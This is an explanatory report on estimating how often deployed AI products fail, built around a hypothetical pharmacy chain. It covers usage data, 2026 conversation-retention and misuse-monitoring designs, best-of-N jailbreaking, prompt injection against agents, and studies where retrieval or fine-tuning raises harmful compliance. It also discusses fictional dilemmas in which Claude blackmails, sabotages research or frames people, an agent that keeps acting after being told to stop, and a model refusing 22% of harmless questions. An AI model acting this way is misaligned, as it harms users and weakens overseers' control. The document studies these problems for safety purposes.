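Anthropic had limited rights to review the research, and the groups may publish findings that embarrass it. It did redact or remove clusters that described how users got around its safeguards, and these clusters covered between 3% and a little over 4% of the conversations in each study. Privacy testers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which is good for privacy but would make a small operator's product even harder to find if Anthropic ever opened its API data in the same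 way.

### Usage figures from other companies

OpenAI's best-known study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. It used automatic classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, so it didn't cover anything sent through OpenAI's API. It also excluded business and education plans, people who had opted out of having their chats used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, and deleted conversations. Even among chat apps, usage of one developer's product is a poor guide to usage of another's. By mid-2025, more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work and only about 4% concerned programming, while coding and related tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025.

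OpenRouter has data on many developers' models because it passes operators' requests on to them. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used its records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments by which companies measure and bill for text. Most of the data covers details such as which model answered and how long the text was, but not the text itself. To find topics, they ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts. Role-play accounted for about half of the tokens that went to models with downloadable weights, a use that would be easy to miss in a study of Claude. But OpenRouter has no record of requests that operators send straight to a developer or a cloud host, or of models they run on their own machines. Counting tokens also gives extra weight to products that send long prompts.

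Most developers publish less than this. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index (2023), none of the ten developers disclosed significant information about the downstream effects of its main model, such as how many people used it, which industries it affected, or how someone could seek redress for harm. Disclosure about usage was still weak in the 2025 edition.

### What usage counts can support

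The Economic Index tracks how people and firms adopt AI, so it is reasonable that it does not measure failures. For tracking adoption, roughly labeling a million conversations is more useful than carefully checking three thousand. Leaving out flagged conversations also makes little difference to an economic analysis.

The Index is still useful to someone who wants to estimate a failure rate. Two routes into the same company differ on almost every measure that Anthropic reports, which is good evidence against assuming that traffic from different routes is alike. The Index can also help an auditor decide where to look. In the March edition, Anthropic reported that automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months. An auditor could check extra records from both, then correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall failure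 rate. The Index cannot show the mix of topics on Bedrock or on Google's service.

Interviews can get around this, since a company can describe its product whichever route its requests take. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, covering how they were adopting AI and what difficulties they had met. An operator could say in an interview how many complaints it gets and how it checks answers. But even a random sample of 58 companies would be too small to settle much, just as 60 clean deployments were still consistent with about 5% being faulty.

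## The 2026 dispute over storing business customers' conversations

A random sample of real conversations would reveal more about errors than interviews with managers would, but only if someone has kept the conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require storage of conversations with its strongest models, even for customers that had arranged for it to store nothing. Many of these customers objected, and by September both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems that leave the text under the customer's control.

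### Zero data retention before June

Zero data retention, under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor answers, has exceptions. If the pharmacy chain uploads its leaflets through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic keeps them until the chain deletes them or they expire. If the chain sends a large batch of requests for later processing, Anthropic keeps that data for 29 days. Anthropic does not block most such features, so a programmer can use one and have data stored without seeing an error message. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years.

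Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that label a request as, for example, an attempt to write malware. It knows how many requests it answers, so it could calculate how often the classifiers flag requests it does not store. But nobody can check whether a label was right once the text of the request is gone.

### The 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires prompts and answers from both to be stored for 30 days on every platform. *Covered Models* sets the 30 days as a minimum, and by November 9 its list had grown to six models. Other Claude models kept their old terms, so a business could still get zero data retention by using a weaker model.

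By default, Anthropic's staff cannot open the stored conversations. If safety software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes a conversation after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS rather than Anthropic holds the stored copy, and AWS enforces the rule through a setting with a minimum level of storage for each model. A customer that has chosen no storage gets an error message from Fable. AWS requires less storage for most of the OpenAI models it hosts, keeping only the traffic that classifiers flag.

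### The case for keeping conversations

Some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 variations will produce at least one success about 95% of the time. A filter that evaluates each request in isolation cannot detect the repetition, but one with access to earlier requests could detect it after a few dozen attempts.

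Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Suppose a thief steals the pharmacy's API key, the password its software uses to reach the model, and has the model write hacking tools. Every request comes from a valid account, and some might pass for ordinary security work. They look strange only when compared with the pharmacy's usual questions about painkillers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company had seen in recent months involved customers' stolen credentials, but gives no number.

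OpenAI accepts this reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the danger of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop, which can happen without an attacker.

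Both companies therefore want software to compare requests over time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, notes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour across time unless it keeps some kind of record. The remaining dispute was over how much of the text to keep, where to keep it and who could look at it.

### What customers objected to

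Many businesses work under rules about who may see certain information. Anthropic's examples include privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. A law firm might breach its duties to a client if an Anthropic reviewer opened even one flagged conversation, so assurances that such reviews are rare and logged would not help the firm much. Customers told Anthropic that they saw value in having a person check the flags, but that the person had to be from their own organization.

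A company that lets a new vendor hold its data also has to notify its customers, update its contracts and satisfy its own rules on storing and auditing sensitive records.

Each additional copy of the conversations also adds to the risk of a breach. Security Arsenal's *Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026) argues that data a provider does not hold cannot leak from that provider. That is true, but moving the copy to the customer's cloud account moves the risk there too. Someone who stole the customer's cloud passwords might be able to read or delete the log.

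Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised a different worry the day after the launch. A White House order had set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release, also with a 30-day window. Forrester suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had become closely related. The connection seems weak, because the order covers unreleased models, not customers' conversations.

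It is hard to tell how many customers were angry. If Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* is right, Microsoft told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work, even though Microsoft sells access to it. Better evidence is that Anthropic then consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important, and changed the design.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

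OpenAI acted first, previewing Private Safety Processing on August 19. It presented this as a way to watch for patterns across requests while still offering zero data retention.

If the pharmacy used it, its software would send a question and get an answer as usual, but the text would stay on infrastructure that the pharmacy controls. OpenAI's automated systems would examine related exchanges together. If they found a worrying pattern, the pharmacy would receive the full alert, while OpenAI would receive only its category and severity, which it could use to decide whether to act against the account. The pharmacy could investigate in its own records and choose to show OpenAI the text if it wanted to appeal. The one exception, as before, is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

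OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with a key that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. A program still has to decrypt the text to check it, and OpenAI has not explained how it would keep its staff from accessing the text while it is decrypted. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses two techniques that could help. Confidential computing uses hardware that shields data from the owner of the machine while a program works on it, and remote attestation lets an outsider confirm which program is running. The talk's summary mentions difficulties with both, including how to handle appeals and software updates.

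OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, neither appears to have happened publicly, so the preview is still the main account of how the system works.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system on September 1. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months helping define who would hold the data and the keys, what the software could access, and when a person could look at the data.

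With all its options switched on, the system stores prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. Automated monitoring scans a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case", containing no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud host's can read the conversations. On Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude, the host runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its systems.

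Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud host for storage and for each time the monitoring reads the files. The customer also loses some features, including batch processing.

The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. The 30-day rule still applies by default. Customers on the new system gained control over the storage, but, as The Stack points out, they still have to store data where the monitoring can reach it.

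The rollout took most of the autumn. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. The system is in public beta for eligible organisations on every major platform except Microsoft Foundry, which Anthropic has promised to add soon.

In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their internal business applications, and AWS's version of this exemption runs until December 31, 2026. For almost three months, some customers used Anthropic's strongest public model without the storage that Anthropic had called necessary. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still checked each request individually. Anthropic may have considered these customers unlikely to cause trouble, or it may have feared losing them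 to OpenAI.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Who else can read it | Who gets the alert | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Claude API terms, Fable models | Anthropic, for 30 days | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Software, and approved Anthropic staff after a flag | Anthropic | The flagged text |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a planned version | The customer | Software only | The customer | Category and severity |
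| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | Software only | The customer | Not stated |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable models | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | Software, and AWS staff after a flag | AWS | None of the text |

### What the new designs give up

Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. That description was out of date a week later, because under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the customer both holds the case and receives the alert. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what it learns when the software finds something.

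Alerting the customer works well if someone has stolen the pharmacy's key, because the pharmacy is the victim and wants to know. If the customer is the sham pharmacy that sells counterfeit pills, the alert would go to the counterfeiters. Anthropic reduces this risk by admitting only eligible organisations. OpenAI deals with it more directly, because it learns the category and severity and can close the account.

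Separate storage may also make it harder to connect events at different companies. If a thief splits an attack between keys stolen from a pharmacy and a bank, each company's files contain only part of the evidence. When Anthropic held both sets of text, its software could in principle compare them. Neither announcement makes clear whether the new monitoring can compare text across customers with separate keys.

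Customers also have to take much on trust. Gogia thinks OpenAI's design is entirely feasible but hard to verify. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found few technical details about either system. Gogia adds that zero data retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer without reducing it. A small pharmacy chain may have only one overworked IT manager to do that work, while a large bank has a security team.

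### Could these systems measure ordinary failures?

As it stands, the monitoring would not detect an incomplete answer about ibuprofen, and neither would the misuse checks that hosts already run. The pharmacy could go a year without a Safety Case while its assistant left out a needed warning every day. The monitoring can catch some failures that involve no bad intent, such as an agent breaking into an internal database its user never asked it to open, but these are rarer and more dramatic than a missing sentence in a reply.

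The older 30-day rule has the same weakness, even though reviewers at Anthropic or AWS can read some of the conversations. They mostly open those that software has flagged. They can learn how many flags were correct, but not how many failures the software missed, because they do not read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

Even so, these systems already have most of what a measurement would need, including stored conversations, software that reads them, and a way to report a result without passing on the text. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers 50,000 questions in a month, 100 of them badly, and the chain runs a program that looks for missing warnings. The program flags 600 replies, and the chain's pharmacists read them all and confirm that 80 are bad. If they stop there, they know only that at least 80 of the 50,000 replies, or 0.16%, were bad.

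Now suppose the pharmacists also read 1,000 replies chosen at random from the 49,400 that the program did not flag, and find nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, those 49,400 replies contain at most about 148 bad ones, so the failure rate is between 0.16% and 0.46%. The true rate is 0.2%. The pharmacists could not set that upper limit without the random sample, but the flags make the estimate more precise. If they had instead chosen all 1,600 replies at random, they would have expected to find about three bad ones, and the range would have been roughly 0.04% to 0.55%.

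The chain could then share four numbers without revealing anything its customers wrote: 50,000 replies, 80 confirmed failures, 1,000 further checks and no further failures. If many operators ran the same check and shared their counts, a developer would no longer have to guess the failure rate in traffic it never sees.

Some operators might not want to reveal their failure counts. Software could add up the counts before anyone outside saw them, but that would hide where the failures are. A total of 400 bad replies from 100 pharmacies could mean four at each, which would suggest a weakness in the model, or 400 at one pharmacy with a broken search.

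The operator would also have a reason to pick easy conversations or to judge its own replies leniently. An outside auditor could make it harder to pick easy conversations by choosing the random numbers that decide which replies the pharmacists read, and remote attestation could show that the agreed program selected them. To reduce lenient judging, the auditor would need to have people with clearance to see the replies judge some of them a second time. Operators that refused to take part would remain as hidden as before, and they might well have the most failures.

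Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's access to the conversations is limited to automated safety monitoring, so the company would probably need new permission from customers to count wrong answers. Neither company's announcement proposes such a count.

The pharmacy chain can keep its own log without waiting for them, whichever model or platform it uses, because its software writes every prompt and receives every answer. It can also compare that log with records that no developer or host has, such as complaints, calls to its pharmacists and later prescriptions. It cannot produce a figure comparable with another pharmacy's on its own, because both would have to count the same errors in the same way.

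## Experiments that add documents or further training to a model

A pharmacy that counts the errors in its system's answers may still not know whether they come from the developer's model, the retrieved leaflets, the fine-tuning or the system prompt. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the model fixed, changing one of the additions and asking the same questions again. Most of their experiments count harmful answers to requests the model should refuse, so they don't measure how often it leaves out a medicine warning.

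### Adding documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, tested how retrieval, technically called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), affects a model's safety. The study put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search engine ranked most relevant. Another model judged whether each answer was safe. Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without, although one might expect a model to be safer when it works from documents that somebody chose.

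| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | Unsafe answers, safe documents | Unsafe answers, unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The search returned an unsafe paragraph for only 5.3% of the questions. About 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers therefore came when it had been given harmless documents. The rise cannot be due to the questions with harmless documents being riskier to begin with, because even if every unsafe answer Llama-3-8B gave without documents had been to those questions, its rate of unsafe answers on them would have been only 0.32%.

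The document labelling is a weaker point. Two models had to agree before a paragraph counted as unsafe, so some unsafe paragraphs were probably labelled safe, although An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and were satisfied with the method.

Across all questions, retrieval multiplied the rate of unsafe answers by about 30 for Llama-3-8B and by 3 to 4 for GPT-4o, and slightly lowered it for Gemma-7B. No single k, the assumed ratio between hidden and visible failure rates, would fit all three. Gemma-7B's low rate of unsafe answers is misleading because the model was bad at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

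Llama-3-8B also gave unsafe answers in more risk categories when it had documents, in all 16 rather than 7. A developer that tested the model without documents and then monitored only the seven categories where it failed would have missed the other nine.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless documents. In some, the model used the material for a harmful purpose. For example, it drew on a passage about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful information from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly involves plain questions, does not fully apply when the model summarises sources, but they did not test that explanation.

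In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly. They gave five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when a document contained the answer. With documents that were only on topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and only Qwen clearly more often. Random documents made every model safer, so a longer prompt is not enough to cause the problem.

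This narrows the Bloomberg finding. Harmless documents can raise the rate of unsafe answers, but in the newer test they clearly did so for one model in five.

The results with random documents also show that a broken product can look safe. The models often declined because the documents lacked the answer, not because the request was harmful. A pharmacy's model might therefore do very well on such a test even if its search always returned the wrong leaflet.

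Llama-3.1-8B answered 4.5% of harmless questions correctly without documents and 87.8% with the right document, but only 20.4% when the right material was mixed with distracting passages. Adding documents can therefore make ordinary failures much rarer and harmful answers more common, though how much ordinary failures fall depends heavily on what the search returns.

The number of harmful answers researchers find also depends on who judges them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three automatic judges and counted an answer as unsafe if two agreed that it was. On questions about fraud, one judge flagged about 15% of answers and another flagged 0.2%. The researchers left out medical advice because its safety depends so much on context. They also left out commercial models, which an operator's product may run on, because sending the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service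 and risked a ban.

The pharmacy can't turn any of these figures into a failure rate without knowing how often its customers make harmful requests. If 50 of its 50,000 monthly questions were harmful, an assistant with Llama-3-8B's rates would give one unsafe answer about every seven months without retrieval, and four or five a month with it. The pharmacy would also have to repeat the comparison with its own search and leaflets, since Wikipedia is a poor substitute for either.

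### Fine-tuning on harmless examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that an operator could weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now outdated, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model the same 330 harmful instructions under the same system prompt. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

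| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The 0.3% is a single answer out of 330, so it is an imprecise estimate, but the rise to 53 answers is not chance. Training in larger steps or smaller batches generally did more damage. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5's final rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above its starting rate, and 1,000 examples did no better.

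Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for this weakening. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts the first explanation. It reports the same weakening in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on maths, sentiment and code data, and tests methods designed to stop models forgetting earlier tasks as a way to prevent it.

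*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tests something closer to the second explanation. It measures how far each harmless example pushes the model's weights against the direction of safety training, then compares the effect of training on the 100 examples that conflict least and on 100 chosen at random. The low-conflict examples did less damage, but models that had complied with none of the harmful requests before training on them complied with more than 52% afterwards. So conflict makes the problem worse, but general drift is enough to cause it.

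Screening the training data won't prevent this problem, because the data contains nothing to flag. The alternative is to test the model again after fine-tuning. For the pharmacy, that means giving the original and fine-tuned models the same harmful requests and ordinary medicine questions, under its actual system prompt. If only the pharmacy can use its fine-tuned model, as on Microsoft's service, it has to run the test itself or give someone else access.

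### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one subject can make it behave badly in unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

The effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model misbehaves on some questions more than others. They found that the model's internal activity as it read each test question, recorded before any narrow training, could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. They also found that narrow training shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training questions and the unrelated test questions, which may be how a narrow fault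 spreads.

Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, argues in an interview summarised by Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment.

An honest operator rarely trains on anything so plainly bad. But if the pharmacists' brisk answers routinely omitted warnings, the chain would be training its model to omit them too. Whether such a mild fault would spread to other subjects is an open question. To find out, the chain would have to test its assistant not only on medicine but also on subjects it was never meant to discuss.

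### Changing the system prompt

The system prompt is the easiest addition to change, but there is less evidence about its effects, and most of it comes from experiments about something else. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, before any fine-tuning, the same 330 instructions under three different system prompts. The model gave the most harmful kind of answer to 6, 15 or 18 of them (1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%), depending only on the system prompt. The difference between 15 and 18 could easily be chance, but the difference between 6 and 18 is harder to attribute to chance.

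An instruction can also have less effect than its writer expects. In experiments by An and colleagues, models gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate whether they were told to answer only from the documents or to use their own knowledge as well.

An assistant's name can affect its behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that a new name detaches the model from the character its safety training gave it. Operators often rename their assistants, so the effect is worth testing in ordinary products, but one fictional scenario with an older model is weak evidence about how an assistant on a pharmacy's help page would behave.

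These experiments mostly vary one addition at a time, whereas the pharmacy uses retrieval, fine-tuning and a system prompt together. Their effects may not simply multiply. Fine-tuning might make a model less careful with documents, or a good system prompt might undo part of the damage. Testing every combination of the three, each present or absent, takes eight versions. At 330 questions per version, that is 2,640 answers, which is manageable and enough to notice a jump like the ones Qi and colleagues found. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.6% would take about 7,800 questions per version.

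### The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

If an operator's additions can change a model's behaviour this much, one may doubt whether it makes sense to call a model safe at all. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, it does not. Their argument does not depend on these experiments, and would apply even to a model whose safety training never weakened. It runs roughly as follows:

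1. Whether an output causes harm often depends on facts outside the text. A phishing email can read like any other work email, and the malicious part is the web page it links to.
2. The model does not have those facts, and somebody who means harm can keep them from it.
3. A model without those facts can avoid helping with the harmful use only by refusing the legitimate uses too. To stop all phishing emails, it would have to stop writing emails.
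4. So nobody can settle whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, and most defences against misuse have to sit elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the first premise has exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense.

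The ibuprofen case falls in that last area, but the second premise fits it well because the model did not know about the diuretic. Nobody was hiding the diuretic, though. Unlike a phisher, who will never supply the web page, an honest pharmacy wants the model to have the full record and can try to supply it. For ordinary failures, then, missing context is a practical problem that better records could reduce. But a test of the bare model still cannot show how often the pharmacy's records are incomplete.

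A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that the skill is in deciding which belong where. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not say that training models to refuse is useless.

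The retrieval experiments give the reply some support. An and colleagues found that models kept mostly the same safety ranking with and without documents, so choosing a safer model usually helps. In the later test, however, Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with relevant ones. A developer's test result can help an operator choose between models, but it doesn't measure how often the operator's product fails.

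Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, because misuse is easier to spot in an account's whole history than in single requests. Cloud hosts would then have this duty for traffic the developer never receives.

### Which training carries over

The case for testing at the model level is stronger if good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues found that it can, depending on how the developer teaches the behaviour. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

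They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations look much less like the test but produced about the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a separate, broader audit.

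Training on near-copies of a test can also improve the score without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved considerably more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed its methods.

Results with documents are less consistent. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories of well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits of training on the constitution survived further training. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic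 chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models, texts and tests, so it is hard to say which of these explains the different results.

Earlier training can also change what later training teaches. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. If fine-tuning by operators works the same way, the pharmacy chain's few thousand examples could affect this year's model and its replacement differently, and the chain would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed versions.

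In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many kinds of data to find some that generalized. But it is a reason not to assume that good behaviour in Anthropic's tests will extend to an unfamiliar system prompt or a pharmacy's leaflets.

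Kutasov and colleagues checked that their improvements survived Anthropic's own later training, which aimed to make the model harmless. A customer's training usually has a different aim, such as teaching a house style, and on older models that kind of training was enough to weaken refusals. For operators that fine-tune, the most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune one of the improved models on a few thousand ordinary business examples and run the dilemmas again.

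## Experiments that give a model tools and tasks of many steps

So far the pharmacy's model has mostly answered questions. Suppose the chain also gives it a nightly job that takes 200 steps, in which it reads the day's refill requests, checks customers' records, compares suppliers' websites, orders what is missing and emails the customers. A model that works through a task by calling tools is an agent, and the software that runs it is a harness. The harness supplies the system prompt and the tools, passes each tool's output back to the model, and trims the record of earlier steps when it grows too long.

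In such a job, a mistake has direct effects, because a wrong order goes straight to the supplier. Each step also builds on the results of earlier ones, so an agent that misreads a dose early in the night may order the wrong tablets and then email the customer the wrong instructions. The agent also reads text from outside, such as a supplier's web page, which could contain wording meant to make the agent do something the pharmacy never asked for. This attack is known as prompt injection. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide such an application into eight stages and point out that the planning and tool-calling stages can repeat, which gives outside text many chances to get in.

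An agent's permissions determine how much damage its mistakes can do. An agent that can only place orders wastes money when it fails, while one that can edit prescription records could hurt somebody. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience of running a browser agent product, argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is too high for an agent with its user's full access to banking, email and company systems.

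### From a rate per step to a rate per task

Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a harmful mistake at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one mistake in a night is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%, which means one bad night every seven weeks. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumption | Nights with a harmful mistake that nobody corrects |
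|---|---|
| 200 independent steps | 2.0% |
| Mistakes happen only on 1 night in 1,000, when a tenth of the steps go wrong | 0.1% |
| The rate climbs steadily from 1 to 5 in 10,000 during the night | 5.8% |
| The agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes | 1.0% |
| A person checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten | 0.2% |
| A person checks only 20 of the steps, equally well | 1.8% |

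In the second row, the average step still fails 1 time in 10,000, but the mistakes happen on the same few nights, perhaps because a supplier has changed its order form. Such clustering can only lower the failure rate per task. However the mistakes are spread, a task of 200 steps can fail on at most 200 × 0.0001, or 2%, of nights.

The third row differs because the average failure rate itself rises. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so a failure rate measured on short tasks may be too low for the later steps of a long one.

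Human approval would be as effective as the fifth row shows only if the person stayed alert through 9,999 harmless steps for every harmful one. Few people will do that, and experienced users of Claude Code often skip approval. Checking 20 steps is more realistic. It barely helps if harm is equally likely at every step, but it helps a great deal if those 20 are the only irreversible steps.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured several of these effects in programming. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never learned the result. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests. If mistakes were independent, 36% of chains (0.95^20) would contain none, and 39% did. At the end of the chain, the code passed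 every test in 51% of cases, because the agents had repaired some of their earlier mistakes.

The requests were far from independent, though. All ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains on their first attempt, and none completed another 16%. If the requests had been independent, almost no chains would have fallen into either group. A request also failed about twice as often when it built on broken code. This does not affect whether a chain has a first mistake, but it leads to more mistakes afterward.

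Without outside help, agents eventually repaired only 14–33% of failed tests. When asked whether code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Telling them that something was wrong and giving them one chance to fix it raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The pharmacy could give this warning itself if it compared each night's orders with the original requests.

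The number of steps also depends on the model. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra made a median of 182 calls per chain and GLM-5.3-Flash made 739, although they completed about the same share of chains. If each call carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, the risk per chain would be 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A pharmacy that switched from the first model to the second could nearly quadruple its risk per night, even if the risk per call stayed the same.

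### The same model in chat and as an agent

These calculations need a rate per step. Taking that rate from chat tests is risky, even though they are inexpensive and plentiful, as an early comparison showed. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful requests in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for the same model with a web browser. For example, the chatbot had to write a harmful email, while the agent had to write and send it.

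When no one tried to trick the models, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as an agent. Claude 3 Opus's rate rose from 2% in chat to 11% as an agent. Llama 3.1's fell from 23% to 10%, although every agent had passed a check that it could do harmless browser tasks. Putting a long stretch of web-page text before the chat request did not raise GPT-4o's rate, so prompt length did not cause the increase. The chat and agent requests were worded slightly differently, which may explain part of the gap, and all of these models are now old.

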